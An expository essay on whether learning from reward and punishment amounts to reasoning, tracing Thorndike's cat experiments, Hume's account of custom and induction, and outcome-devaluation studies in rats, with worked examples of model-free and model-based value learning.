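# Whether learning from reward and punishment can amount to reasoning, and what this means for machine understanding

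## Learning from reward, and three things "reasoning" can mean

In reward learning, actions become more or less likely depending on the reward or punishment that follows them. Psychologists have studied it in animals and people since the 1890s. Computer scientists call it reinforcement learning and use it to train programs, including the language models behind today's chatbots. The dispute over whether such learning can amount to reasoning is older. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that animals learn from experience without argument, through custom, the habit of expecting whatever has usually followed, and that people mostly do the same. Philosophers and psychologists who think reasoning takes more than this have proposed tests to distinguish it from conditioning, which is learning from repeated pairings of events. A further question is whether a system that passes such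 tests also understands its output.

Much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous words. Someone who says that a dog or a program "learns only from reward" may be describing how it was trained or what goes on inside it afterwards. "Reasoning" has at least three meanings, and almost any dog can reason in one of those senses.

### Thorndike's puzzle boxes

Books on animal intelligence in the late nineteenth century relied on anecdotes. A writer would report that a cat had opened a latched door and conclude that the cat had worked out how latches operate. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike objected that nobody reported all the cats that failed to open a door, so he ran experiments instead. He put a hungry cat in a wooden cage about twenty inches long, fifteen wide and twelve high, with food in plain view outside, and timed its escape. In the simplest cage, the cat could draw the bolt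 by pulling a wire loop. Other cages had a wooden button to turn or a lever to press, and the hardest required three separate acts.

The cats clawed, bit and squeezed at everything until some movement happened to open the door. Over later trials, they gradually stopped making the useless movements. One cat in the loop box took 160 seconds to escape the first time, then 30, 90, 60 and 15. By the last few of its 24 trials, it needed six or seven seconds.

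Thorndike read these curves as evidence against reasoning. A cat that understood the mechanism would go straight to the right act on every later trial, so its curve would drop suddenly and stay down. He allowed that an animal might learn a very easy act from one success without any inference, so only a sudden drop on a difficult box would count as evidence of reasoning, and he found none. He also argued that a cat that had inferred how to escape would be unlikely to lose the ability, and cited two cats in a box with a thumb latch. One of them got out six times, once in fifty seconds, and then failed four times in a row, the last time after a full hour.

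This is good evidence that those cats did not see through those boxes. It is weaker as evidence about what cats can do in general, because some of the boxes gave them very little to see through. In one, the string from the loop to the bolt ran outside the cage, out of sight. In another, Thorndike opened the door whenever the cat licked itself, and no amount of looking around would have revealed that to anyone. (The cats learned it all the same, and the lick dwindled to a quick turn of the head.)

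In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) generalized the result into the law of effect. When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, and so more likely to recur when it does. Discomfort weakens the connection, and more satisfaction or discomfort means a larger change. Thorndike defined a "satisfying" state as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or keep. The law needs such a definition because it could never turn out false if "satisfying" just meant "whatever strengthens a response". Thorndike also thought timing mattered. He expected that a cat would quickly learn to turn a button that opened the door one second later, but would almost certainly never learn to if the door took five hundred seconds to open.

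One can accept the law of effect as only a description of which responses become more frequent. Thorndike also took it to describe a mechanism, in which reward strengthens a bond between a situation and a response, and the bond contains no thought of the food. That mechanism could be wrong even if the description is right. Thorndike added a second law, that repetition also strengthens a bond, and claimed that "the laws of exercise and effect account for all learning", including human inference.

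### Two kinds of conditioning

Thorndike's cats learned by instrumental conditioning, which is learning from repeated pairings of an action and its outcome. Pavlovian conditioning is learning from repeated pairings of two events, whatever the animal does in between. It is named after the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov, who studied how dogs salivate at signs of food. *Interindividual differences in Pavlovian influence on learning are consistent* recounts that Pavlov later read the American work and credited Thorndike with the first steps.

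*The influence of nucleus accumbens shell D1 and D2 neurons* describes an experiment that used both Pavlovian and instrumental training. In the Pavlovian half, the animals heard two sounds, white noise and a clicker, for eight days. Grain pellets arrived during one sound and sugar solution during the other, and the animals did not have to do anything to get them. The experimenters counted how often each animal went to the food tray during the sound, compared with the two minutes before it. In the instrumental half, also eight days, the animals had to press one lever to earn pellets and another to earn sugar.

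Pavlovian and instrumental conditioning are harder to separate in practice. Lewon and Domjan (2026), in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, argue that every instrumental procedure includes Pavlovian pairings, because the animal always acts in some surroundings and those surroundings come before the reward. For Thorndike's cats, the inside of the box regularly came before the food, whatever the cat did. Lewon and Domjan also argue that Pavlovian conditioning can produce moods and motives that change what the animal does later, so it isn't limited to glands and gut reactions, as was once thought.

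On the usual account, both procedures create an association, a learned link by which one event or idea brings another to mind or triggers a response. A clicker might make the animal think of sugar, or it might send the animal to the tray without any thought of sugar. Thorndike held that animal learning is mostly of the second kind, a direct link from a sight or sound to an impulse to act.

### From a stored value to a choice

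The simplest mathematical version of reward learning keeps a single number, V, for how much reward to expect from something, such as pulling the loop. After each trial the learner compares V with the reward r that arrived and moves V part of the way toward it:

V becomes V + a(r − V)

Here a, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1, and r − V is the prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. Take a = 0.5, a reward of 1 on every trial, and V starting at 0. After one trial V is 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. After two it is 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75, and after three it is 0.75 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.875. Each trial halves the error, so V approaches 1 more and more slowly. If the reward then stops, the error becomes negative and V falls to 0.4375 on the next trial. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner built their 1972 model of Pavlovian conditioning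 around this kind of error, so the arithmetic applies to more than one kind of conditioning.

Reward and value are easy to confuse, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists this confusion first among practical pitfalls. Reward is what the learner receives on a given trial. Value, V, is a running average of past rewards. At a = 0.5, the latest reward has a weight of one half, the one before it a quarter, and so on. The average doesn't record what the rewards were, so fish, freedom and a pat on the head could all produce the same V of 0.875.

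A learner also needs a way to choose an action from these numbers. A policy is a rule that assigns to each situation an action, or a probability for each possible action. For example, a policy might be to usually take the action with the highest stored value and occasionally try another. A learner that works like this is model-free, meaning that it chooses by the stored values of actions without predicting their outcomes. A model-based learner predicts the outcomes of each action, multiplies the probability of each outcome by what that outcome is now worth, and adds up the results. If pulling the loop opens the door nine times in ten and the fish outside is worth 1, pulling the loop is worth 0.9.

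As long as nothing changes, the two methods lead to much the same choice, since a model-free learner that has pulled the loop many times will also have a stored value near 0.9. They differ if the chooser sees someone cut the string. A model-based chooser whose model includes the string sets the probability of escape to zero and leaves the loop alone. A model-free chooser still has its old value and has to pull the loop several times before that value falls. The two differ in the same way when the worth of the outcome changes. Experimenters test this by spoiling a reward away from the task and watching whether the animal still works for it.

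A table with one value per action is enough for a cat in a box, but it is impractical for a board game with more positions than anyone could list. For such games engineers use a neural network, a program in which many simple units pass numbers to one another over connections of adjustable strength. The network takes the position as numbers and outputs either a value or a probability for each move. If it outputs probabilities, the network is itself the policy. Training by reward adjusts the connection strengths a little at a time, so that moves that led to more reward become more probable. The engineers choose the reward and the rule of adjustment, but they do not specify what the units between input and output should compute.

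### Three senses of reasoning

*Animal Cognition* (2021), an encyclopedia entry, points out that how researchers define a mental capacity affects which animals they study, what methods they use and what they accept as evidence. This is clearly true of reasoning.

On the most generous definition, a creature reasons when it passes from present information to a fitting expectation. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, the British psychologist Morgan readily agreed that animals reason in this sense. He discussed a terrier that chased a rabbit down a curved shrubbery nearly every morning and each time lost it in a drain at the far end. One day the dog ran straight to the drain, waited there, and caught the rabbit. An earlier writer had credited the dog with knowing that the chord of a circle is shorter than its arc. Morgan thought it enough that the sight of the rabbit suggested the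 drain. L. T. Hobhouse, who ran animal experiments of his own, replied that the dog wanted the rabbit, so to explain the shortcut we have to suppose it expected the rabbit to be at the drain shortly. Morgan answered that he had meant such an expectation all along, but Hobhouse was right that a bare link from rabbit to drain would not explain why the dog ran there.

People constantly form expectations like this, with as little reflection. Morgan took an example from A. J. Kinnaman, who studied two rhesus monkeys. A man handles a vine without harm, and the next day he handles another that looks like it and is poisoned. He never told himself that the vines were alike and that the second must therefore be safe. He may not be able to name a likeness even when someone asks.

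A more demanding definition requires the creature to work out the consequences of options it has never tried. It may have experience of the parts, but not of this particular act leading to this particular result. Alexander Hill, whose account Morgan reprinted from the journal *Nature*, ran a similar test with his fox terrier, Peter. Hill taught Peter to open a box by lifting a stiff latch with his nose and rewarded him for it, but never put food inside. Then he sent the dog to bed without supper and next morning shut a hot grilled bone in the box. Peter smelled the bone, ducked his head as if to lift the latch, stopped, pushed the box about and gave up. Later that day, after a twelve-mile run, he went straight to the box, opened it and took the bone. A second attempt a fortnight later went the same way.

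Hill concluded that Peter knew how to open the box and knew that there was meat in it, but did not connect the two facts. He thought the dog succeeded later because the bone had cooled and, with less smell to distract him, he fell back on his old trick when he saw the latch. That may be right, but a strong smell could also distract a hungry dog that was able to make the inference, and Hill tested only one dog. He could not continue the experiment, because from then on Peter looked for food every time he opened the box.

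On the strictest of the three definitions, to reason is to draw a conclusion because one takes the premises to support it. Philosophers call this requirement the taking condition. Suppose a woman believes that the park gate is locked on Sundays and that today is Sunday, and comes to believe that the gate is locked. She meets the condition if she believes this because she sees that the other two beliefs support it. She doesn't meet it if the thought of Sunday merely brings up a picture of a locked gate, even though her conclusion is the same and just as true. Being able to work out consequences isn't enough to meet the condition either. A chess program can calculate where a move it has never played will lead, but that doesn't settle whether it takes any premise to support a conclusion.

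Morgan reserved the word "reason" for a process that goes part of the way toward this, in which the agent picks out the relation between means and end and acts in light of it. Hobhouse thought any such boundary arbitrary. When a horse learns to lift a latch, we say that it has merely found out what to do, but when a man explains how pressing at one point lifts the latch out of its catch at another, we say that he reasons. A physicist could object that the man understands nothing until he sees the principle of the lever, and a metaphysician could object to the physicist's understanding in turn. Morgan replied that he was asking whether animals analyze at all, and that Hobhouse himself had found no analysis in his animals, except possibly the monkeys. This answers Hobhouse's objection for horses, but it does not settle how explicit a person's grasp of her premises has to be before she counts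 as taking them to support anything.

### What trained a system, and what the system now does

Morgan's fox terrier, Tony, could let himself out into the road by lifting the latch of an iron gate with his head. Morgan had watched the habit form. At first Tony ran up and down a low wall, poking his head between the railings to look at the road, until he happened to look out underneath the latch and the gate swung open. It took nearly three weeks and about a dozen outings before he went to the right place without fumbling. A stranger who saw only the finished habit would have said that the dog knew how gates work.

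Getting out into the road was the reward that shaped the habit, but that leaves open what was going on in Tony when he lifted the latch at the end of those three weeks. Morgan considered whether the sight of the gate directly prompted the movement or the dog had formed an idea of the latch as a means of getting out. He chose the first explanation, and the slow, fumbling start is some evidence for it. But he also needed his rule that one should never explain an animal's act by a higher mental process when a lower one will do. That rule is a principle for choosing between explanations, not evidence about the dog.

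The gap is easier to see with a person at the same gate. A new lodger, hurrying in the dark, fumbles with the latch until it opens. Getting out rewards her, and after a few weeks her hand goes straight to the right place. She may have only a habit, or she may have noticed that the bar sits in a catch and that lifting frees it. The reward, the fumbling and what a neighbor sees each morning are the same in either case. The landlord could find out which it is by fitting a latch that opens when pushed down. If she has only the habit, she will keep pushing up for a while, but if she knows about the catch, she will look at where the bar sits and push down.

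## Hume's dog: inference from experience without argument

Hume gave the example of a dog that hears anger in its master's voice and foresees a beating in *Of the reason of animals*, a short chapter of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He reworked the chapter for *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). In both versions, he argued that the dog draws a real inference without going through any argument, and that people do the same when they learn from experience.

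### The argument in two steps

Hume first had to show that animals make inferences at all, so he compared young animals with old ones. A horse used to the fields knows what height it can clear and won't try a higher fence. An old greyhound leaves the tiring part of the chase to the younger dogs and places itself where the hare will double back, much as Morgan's terrier later learned to wait at the drain. Training provides clearer evidence. A dog that has been whipped fears a raised whip before it is struck. A dog also learns from experience to connect an arbitrary sound, its name, with its master's call. In each case the animal goes beyond what it perceives and expects what has followed similar things before.

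In the *Treatise*, Hume added a way to check that experience is responsible. If someone beats a dog after one sign for some time, then after a different sign instead, he wrote, the dog will change its conclusion to match its latest experience. He did not report testing this, but learning by prediction error gives the same result. Each time the old sign appears without a beating, the dog's expectation of a beating after that sign falls, and each beating after the new sign raises the expectation for that one.

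The second step is that the dog cannot have reached its expectation by argument. The argument would have to show that like events must follow like objects and that nature will always be regular. Hume wrote that such an argument, if it exists, would take a philosophical genius to find, so the dog cannot have found it. Children and most adults haven't found it either, and philosophers don't use it when they step back from a fire. Hume added that knowing what causes will do matters too much in life to depend on anything as unreliable as argument. The expectation must therefore come from custom, which leads the animal from seeing one thing to imagining what usually accompanies it, and makes the animal believe in what it imagines.

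### Why the argument would be circular

Hume also thought that not even a genius could find a sound argument of this kind. Millican (2012) sets out Hume's reasons step by step in *Hume's 'Scepticism' about Induction*.

Someone sees a flame and expects heat. The look of the flame doesn't imply heat, since a cold flame is conceivable, so the expectation must come from having felt heat near earlier flames. To get from those flames to this one by reason, she would need the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which commentators call the Uniformity Principle. Hume, following John Locke, recognized two kinds of argument that might establish it. A demonstrative argument, the kind mathematicians use, makes the denial of its conclusion inconceivable. It can't establish the Uniformity Principle, because anyone can conceive that the course of nature might change tomorrow.

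The other kind is a probable argument, which draws on experience to reach a conclusion about matters of fact. Suppose she argues that nature has been regular every day so far, and so will probably be regular tomorrow. She is assuming that past days are a guide to future ones, which is the point in question. Observing nature for another year wouldn't help, because she would still need the same assumption to draw a conclusion about the next day.

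As Millican reads him, Hume thought that extrapolation has no independent rational warrant but is still the only legitimate way to learn about what we haven't observed. Hume did not conclude that people should stop forming expectations. Nobody can stop, and anyone who did would soon die.

The circularity shows only that there is no good argument for the Uniformity Principle. People often believe things because of bad arguments, so perhaps everyone tacitly relies on the circular one. *Hume on Induction and the Faculties* recounts that Millican pressed a version of this objection against scholars who take Hume to be only describing how we infer. He argued that a faculty of inference would have to include bad inferences as well as good ones. The dog helps answer the objection, because it expects the beating, and it is hard to believe that a dog has even a bad argument about the course of nature.

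### One explanation for beasts and people

Hume extended his account from dogs to people with a test he called a touchstone. If people and animals perform the same mental operation, an explanation of it has to fit both. We judge that animals' inner workings resemble ours because their behavior does, and by the same reasoning the causes of those workings should also be alike. He thought philosophers' theories usually fail this test because they require a subtlety of thought beyond animals, children and even ordinary adults. He promised to adopt any rival account that explained belief without custom and applied equally to animals and people.

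Fry (2016), in *Skeptical Influences on Hume's View of Animal Reasoning*, points out that earlier skeptics such as Montaigne drew conclusions about animals from their resemblance to us. Hume argued in the opposite direction, from animals to people, so he needed the animal case to be the clearer of the two, and he said that it was.

In *Hume's Touchstone*, Baier (2010) finds that Hume's account of causal inference passes his own test, which is that an explanation of a mental ability we share with animals must work for them too. His account of our belief in lasting objects is a harder case. In the *Treatise*, he says we believe the same table is still there after we look away because we notice how constant and coherent our impressions are, overlook the interruptions and disguise the changes. A dog knows its master when he comes back into the room, but it isn't obvious that the dog does all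 of this.

The touchstone can also mislead where it seems to work. It applies only to operations that people and animals share, and similar behavior is weak evidence of a shared operation. The lodger who opens the gate from mere habit makes the same movement as the lodger who understands the catch. A dog and a cook may both draw back from a hot pan, but the cook may also know that iron holds heat and that a cloth would help. Hume can fairly say that she needed none of this knowledge to draw back, but that doesn't show that custom explains what she does next.

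Hume's system also has an internal difficulty, which *Hume on Nonhuman Animals, Causal Reasoning, and General Thoughts* (2021) presents as three claims that cannot all be true: causal reasoning requires general thoughts, general thoughts require language, and animals reason about causes but have no language. The paper's solution is to recognize a basic level of general thinking that doesn't require language but is needed both to reason about causes and to learn a language. Language then makes a higher level possible. This solution seems right, since a child who couldn't already treat two dogs as alike could hardly learn the word "dog".

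### Whether Hume's animals reason

Hume appears to contradict himself about whether animals reason. In the *Treatise*, he wrote that no truth is more evident than that beasts have "thought and reason as well as men". In the *Enquiry*, he wrote that animals "are not guided in these inferences by reasoning". Both views are in both books, so a change of mind doesn't explain the difference. In the *Treatise* he also denied that beasts ever reach a general conclusion by argument. In the *Enquiry*, in the paragraph after the denial, he wrote that the "experimental reasoning" we share with beasts is a kind of instinct.

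Until about 1990, the usual explanation was that Hume used "reason" in two senses. In the narrow sense it meant deduction with complete certainty, a conception he wanted to discredit, and in the looser sense it meant the ordinary thinking he approved of. *Hume on Induction and the Faculties* lists Baier, in her earlier work, among the defenders of a view like this. In *Reason, Induction and Causation in Hume's Philosophy* (2011), Garrett and Millican recall that they each came to reject it independently. The argument about the flame shows one problem with this explanation. If "reason" had meant only deduction, Hume could have stopped after ruling out demonstrative arguments, without also having to show that probable ones fail.

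Garrett holds that Hume always used "reason" to mean the faculty of making inferences, and was making a claim about what causes them. When the dog expects a beating, it makes an inference, so it reasons. But no further reasoning, about the uniformity of nature or anything else, produced that inference. Garrett compares custom to a subcontractor, because reason depends on a step from past cases to the new one that it cannot make itself, and the imagination makes that step by habit. On this reading, Hume's two statements are both true with "reason" used in the same sense.

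Millican at first thought that Hume's argument about induction was aimed at Locke's notion of reason as a power of perceiving truth, including self-evident truth. He later accepted that the notion is Hume's own. Scholars still disagree about how broad it is. *Hume on Induction and the Faculties* argues for a broad notion on the grounds that Hume used "reason" and "the understanding" as names for the same thing. When he reworked a footnote for another part of the *Treatise*, for example, he replaced one word with the other without changing the meaning. If this is right, Hume denied that any kind of intellectual insight, including argument, produces our expectations.

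This matters little for the dog, since nobody credits it with insight into nature's uniformity. The definition of reasoning matters more. In another footnote, Hume criticized logicians for defining reasoning as joining two ideas by means of a third, because he thought we can infer a cause directly from its effect. The dog therefore reasons by Hume's definition but not by the logicians'. Garrett's reading fits the chapters on animals best, because it lets us take what Hume wrote in each of them at face value, but it gives the dog reason only in the broad sense of forming a fitting expectation.

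### Better and worse reasoners

In the long note, Hume asks why a person reasons better than a dog, or better than another person, if custom produces inferences in all of them. People differ in attention and memory, in how many causes they can keep in view at once, and in how long a chain of consequences they can follow before their ideas get muddled. The circumstance that produces an effect is also usually mixed with irrelevant ones, and separating them takes care. If a man in a hat beats a dog for barking, the dog may come to fear hats. People generalize too hastily, and prejudice and party influence some more than others. People with more experience have more analogies to draw on, and anyone who trusts testimony can learn from other people's experience through books and conversation.

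Boyle (2003), in *Hume on Animal Reason*, argues that Hume can accept differences between human and animal reasoning without giving either a special capacity that the other lacks. Most of the items in the note support her reading. Books fit it less well, because a dog can't read at all. The note covers only reasoning about facts and causes, so it does not explain why people can do geometry.

Hume's first item describes a difference of degree, but it also answers an objection to custom, which is that people often learn from one case, before any repetition could form a habit. He wrote that after living for a while in a regular world, we acquire a general habit of transferring the known to the unknown, and from then on we can treat even one experiment as a basis for reasoning. A woman who burns her hand once on a new kind of stove doesn't need a second burn. The repetition lies in all the earlier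 occasions on which a single trial turned out to be a good guide, and through custom she has learned from them how much to infer from one burn.

### Descartes and the breadth of reason

René Descartes had argued in the *Discourse on Method* (1637) that animals have no reason at all. He called reason a "universal instrument" because it serves in every kind of situation, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each thing it does. Mattey, in *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, describes two tests that Descartes devised and thought animals fail. The first is whether they can express thoughts in rational discourse. Descartes thought that even madmen and the stupidest child invent signs to make themselves understood, and that no animal does. The second is whether they can solve problems in general, however well they perform special tasks. A bird's skill in building a nest is no evidence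 of reason if the bird can do nothing comparable elsewhere.

Hume agreed about the nest and attributed it to instinct. But he also thought that trainers can use reward and punishment to teach an animal any course of action, however contrary to its nature. That is a kind of breadth. A trainer who teaches a dog forty tricks shows that it can acquire forty dispositions, each through its own course of rewards. Descartes meant a different kind of breadth, and was asking what a creature does when nobody has trained it for the situation. Hill's fox terrier, who had learned to open the box and could smell the bone inside, is a fair example of a dog that failed at this.

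People also fail outside what they know, so nobody's reason is universal if "universal" means covering every situation. It seems better to treat breadth as a matter of degree, which Hume's note allows. Descartes's argument still raises a good question about how widely a given animal can apply what it learns.

### What the argument leaves open

Hume inferred from the absence of one abstruse argument that custom alone guides animals. A dog that has no views about the uniformity of nature might still reason in other ways. Suppose it has learned in one house that a bell brings a visitor, and in another that visitors bring biscuits. If it hears the bell and goes to look for biscuits, custom may have supplied both links, but the dog has never known a bell to lead to biscuits. Putting the links together comes close to reasoning in the more demanding sense. Hume's argument is only about the single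 link, and he did not rule out joining links, since his note mentions chains of consequences. We need experiments to find out whether an animal can join two.

Hume also assumed that a creature does not use an argument too "abstruse" for it to find, but creatures carry out many processes that they could not state or follow. A dog can judge how far away a ball is partly from the slightly different views of its two eyes, without knowing any trigonometry. Perhaps something in the dog's brain also weighs past cases in a way that a statistician would recognize. Hume could accept this, because he described experimental reasoning as a "mechanical power" that acts in us without our knowledge. He would not call the weighing an argument. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it means he has shown only that the dog does not argue explicitly.

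A person may also take her premises to support her conclusion without being able to prove that inference in general is reliable. The woman who works out that the park gate is locked sees that her two beliefs about Sunday support this. If she also needed a premise that the inference is a good one, she would need another premise to justify using that one, and so on without end. Similarly, someone can take a hundred past burns as a reason to expect another, though Hume is right that she can't ultimately justify doing so. (Immanuel Kant later required more of a reasoner, that it be able to criticize its own grounds.) Hume's argument doesn't settle whether the dog takes its past beatings as a reason for anything or merely expects another.

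### Whether custom is reward learning

Hume gives rewards and punishments a different role from the one Thorndike gave them. When Hume's dog sees the whip, it thinks of the pain it has learned to expect, whereas Thorndike's cats had no need to think of the food. Most of Hume's other examples involve no reward, such as people expecting weight from iron and heat from a flame. In Millican's account of the mechanism, constant conjunction is enough to form such links.

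This makes custom closer to Pavlovian conditioning than to instrumental conditioning. Elsewhere in the *Enquiry*, Hume defined custom more broadly, as any tendency to repeat an act that comes from having done it repeatedly, without reasoning. Even this broader definition is closer to Thorndike's second law, under which repetition strengthens a bond, than to his law of effect.

It is safer to read Hume as describing learning from conjunctions in general than to read custom as reinforcement. Reward learning fits his description where one of the events is the creature's own act and the other is something it wants or fears. The reinforcement reading counts a correct expectation as a success and a mistaken one as a failure, so that custom strengthens dispositions that succeed, in expectation or in action, and weakens those that fail. Hume's insistence that we learn as beasts do, together with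 his remark about training them by reward and punishment, gives this reading some support. But it stretches the word "reward". If merely being right is a reward, then every process that corrects its own errors is reward learning, and the term no longer separates learning what will happen from learning what to do.

### How reward can select a better way of learning

The reinforcement reading also lets us ask, in quantitative terms, how far a learner could get if it began with only a simple form of custom.

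A learner that looks for food in one of two boxes, A and B, could choose between them by simple reinforcement. It starts with an urn containing one ball marked A and one marked B. On each play it draws a ball at random, opens the matching box and returns the ball. If it found food, it adds another ball with the same letter. After two successes with A, the urn holds three A balls and one B, so the learner will open A with probability 3/4. Under a rival rule, win-stay/lose-shift, the learner keeps opening the same box while it finds food there and switches whenever the box is empty.

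Neither rule is better on every problem. In the fixed-box problem, the experimenter picks a box at random and puts the food there on all ten plays. Win-stay/lose-shift is right ten times if its first guess is right and nine times if it isn't, so its average success rate is 0.95. Simple reinforcement sometimes draws the wrong letter, and its rate in simulations is only 0.74. In the random-box problem, the food is in a favored box with probability 2/3 and in the other with probability 1/3, independently on each of a thousand plays. The best policy is always to open the favored box, which succeeds about 0.67 of the time. Simple reinforcement gets 0.63. Win-stay/lose-shift gets 0.55, because it leaves the favored box every time that box is empty.

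A reinforcement learner can find out which rule to use by the same method it uses to choose a box. It gives each rule a weight of 1. Before each ten-play problem it picks a rule with probability proportional to its weight, follows the rule for all ten plays, and adds the success rate to that rule's weight. Suppose it faces fixed-box problems, picks simple reinforcement first and finds food seven times out of ten. Simple reinforcement now has a weight of 1.7 and win-stay/lose-shift still has 1, so the learner will pick simple reinforcement again with probability 1.7/2.7, or about 0.63, even though it is the worse rule. But win-stay/lose-shift gains 0.95 on average each time the learner uses it, while simple reinforcement gains 0.74, so over many problems the learner comes to favor win-stay/lose-shift.

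The learner comes to favor the better rule slowly. Its average probability of picking that rule is about 0.81 after ten thousand problems and about 0.91 after a million. No animal faces a million such problems in its life, but a modest penalty for failure often makes learning much faster. There is also a mathematical guarantee that if one option's expected return is always greater than every rival's by some fixed factor above 1, then with probability 1 the learner's chance of choosing that option approaches 1 as trials continue. Here the factor is 0.95/0.74, or about 1.28. On random-box problems, the same process leads the learner to keep simple reinforcement.

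This is a simple example of the general habit Hume described. The learner has no belief about which rule is better, but repeated success leads it to treat a single trial as decisive in one kind of problem and not in the other.

The rules available to a learner could also include calculation. In the Monty Hall game, a host hides a prize in one of three boxes and a contestant picks one. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens an empty box from the other two and lets the contestant switch. Switching wins with probability 2/3. A simple reinforcement learner soon learns to switch without understanding why it works. A contestant who can represent the rules of the game and calculate probabilities from them might come to rely on calculation because it has led to rewards before. Both contestants learn from reward and choose to switch, but only the second calculates the odds.

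Reward selects among rules that the learner already has, so it does not explain how that contestant became able to calculate. The learner also has to keep separate weights for fixed-box and random-box problems, and in the simulations the modeler, rather than the learner, sorts the problems. Descartes might have said that he would expect a machine to have just such a stock of special rules, each for its own kind of problem.

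A good record doesn't get the learner out of Hume's circle either. For any learning rule, we can describe a world in which its predictions keep failing. If the experimenter began moving the food to the other box after every success, win-stay/lose-shift would find the food only on every other play. A learner with a million past successes would still keep using the rule for a very long time.

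## Rats that stop working for food that made them ill

Thorndike held that the bond strengthened by reward contains no thought of the food. If he was right, a rat that has learned to press a lever for sugar should keep pressing after it has come to dislike sugar, at least until a press brings it some. Experimenters test this with outcome devaluation, in which they make the reward unpleasant to the rat outside the lever-pressing task.

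### Spoiling the pellets away from the lever

The Cambridge psychologists Adams and Dickinson reported two experiments with hungry rats in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson summarize the procedure in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (2005). The rats first learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Then one group ate pellets and received an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. For a comparison group, the pellets and the illness came at separate times. After several pairings, the first group ate fewer pellets than the second. The experimenters then let all the rats press the lever again, but delivered no pellets. The rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less than the others.

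The comparison group had been ill too, so illness alone doesn't explain the difference. No rat had ever pressed the lever and received a pellet it disliked. The first group had learned in one place that pressing the lever brings pellets and in another that the pellets were nasty, and it acted on both facts together. Hill's fox terrier had failed to make this kind of connection.

The experimenters have to run the final test without pellets. If they delivered pellets, each press would bring the rat something unpleasant, and the law of effect already predicts that a rat will give up an act with unpleasant results. In a later study by Balleine and colleagues, thirsty rats had to pull a chain and press a lever, in a set order, for sugar solution. After the sugar had been paired with illness, the rats cut back on only the second action when tested without sugar, but quickly cut back on both when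 the experimenters delivered sugar again.

### The same test in numbers

Suppose a model-free learner, which chooses by stored values, has pressed the lever three times for good pellets and holds a value of 0.875 for pressing. It then eats pellets elsewhere and falls ill. It hasn't pressed the lever in the meantime, so its value for pressing is still 0.875 when it returns, the same as for a learner from the comparison group. Neither receives any pellets in the test, so both values fall to about 0.44 after one press and about 0.22 after two, and the two learners give up at the same rate.

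A model-based learner, which predicts outcomes and evaluates them, keeps the chance of getting a pellet separate from the pellet's worth. If a press brings a pellet nine times in ten and a pellet is worth 1, pressing is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If illness then reduces the pellet's worth to 0, pressing is worth 0.9 × 0 = 0, and the learner doesn't press even once. The comparison learner still values pressing at 0.9, so it starts pressing.

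Suppose the test did deliver spoiled pellets, each with a reward of −1. After one press, the model-free learner's value for pressing would fall from 0.875 to 0.875 + 0.5 × (−1 − 0.875), or about −0.06. This learner would stop pressing almost as soon as the model-based one, and an observer counting presses over half an hour could hardly tell them apart.

The real rats pressed less but didn't stop. A mixture of the two methods would produce this pattern. If each contributed half, the value of pressing at the start of the test would be about 0.44, between the model-free learner's 0.875 and the model-based learner's 0. But rats that still liked the pellets a little would also keep pressing, so the remaining presses aren't good evidence of habit.

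### A belief and a desire

Dickinson and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes used results like these to say when an animal's act should be explained the way we explain a person's. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) restates their proposal from five years earlier that an animal acts intentionally only if its act comes from a rational combination of a desire for some outcome and a belief that the act causes access to it. The act should therefore change when the animal stops wanting the outcome (the desire criterion) and when the act stops bringing the outcome about (the belief criterion).

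Heyes and Dickinson argued that talk of beliefs and desires means little without criteria that something could fail. People readily attribute wishes to sunflowers that turn toward the light. Such criteria are hard to apply in the wild because evolution can produce an inborn tendency to run toward food. Running toward food nearly always gets an animal closer to it, so the behavior looks sensible whether or not the animal expects anything from running. Experimenters therefore have to arrange a situation in which the usual act no longer works.

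An omission schedule provides the reward only when the animal does *not* perform the act. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal preceded food and so pecked at the signal whenever it appeared. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the bird pecked. The bird gradually stopped pecking, the food returned, and the bird began pecking again. It went through two full cycles in forty trials, and such cycles can continue indefinitely.

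In a similar test by Hershberger, chicks kept running toward a food bowl when they would have done better to move away, but they still got the food about 30 percent of the time. The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff had suggested that this might be enough to maintain a belief that approaching works. The pigeon's cycles are harder to explain that way. If the bird pecked because it believed that pecking produced food, getting food without pecking should have weakened the belief, but it led the bird to peck again. Pavlovian conditioning explains the cycle easily, since the signal attracts pecks when food has followed it and loses its attraction when food has not.

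The pigeon may still believe, for example, that the signal means food. Heyes and Dickinson accept that a belief could cause an act that makes no sense in light of that belief, but they doubt that anyone could tell such a case from one with no belief at all. This difficulty is a good reason not to cite the pecking as evidence of belief, but it isn't evidence that the pigeon has no beliefs.

Rats do better on the belief criterion. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes contingency degradation, in which a rat that has learned to press a lever for pellets then gets them whether or not it presses, and so presses less. A model-free learner that stores one value for pressing and another for waiting would also press less, because free pellets raise the value of waiting until pressing has no advantage, so this result is limited evidence of belief. Devaluation is a better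 test of whether the rat connects the lever with pellets in particular, since a stored value contains no record of what the reward was.

### Rats that have to taste the food again

A rat can fail a devaluation test and still be acting for the sake of the outcome. In an example from Heyes and Dickinson, rats that work for sugar solution when hungry change how hard they work when they become thirsty instead, but only if they have already consumed the sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this would conclude that rats without this experience had no desire for the outcome, although they just hadn't yet learned how good it was when they were thirsty.

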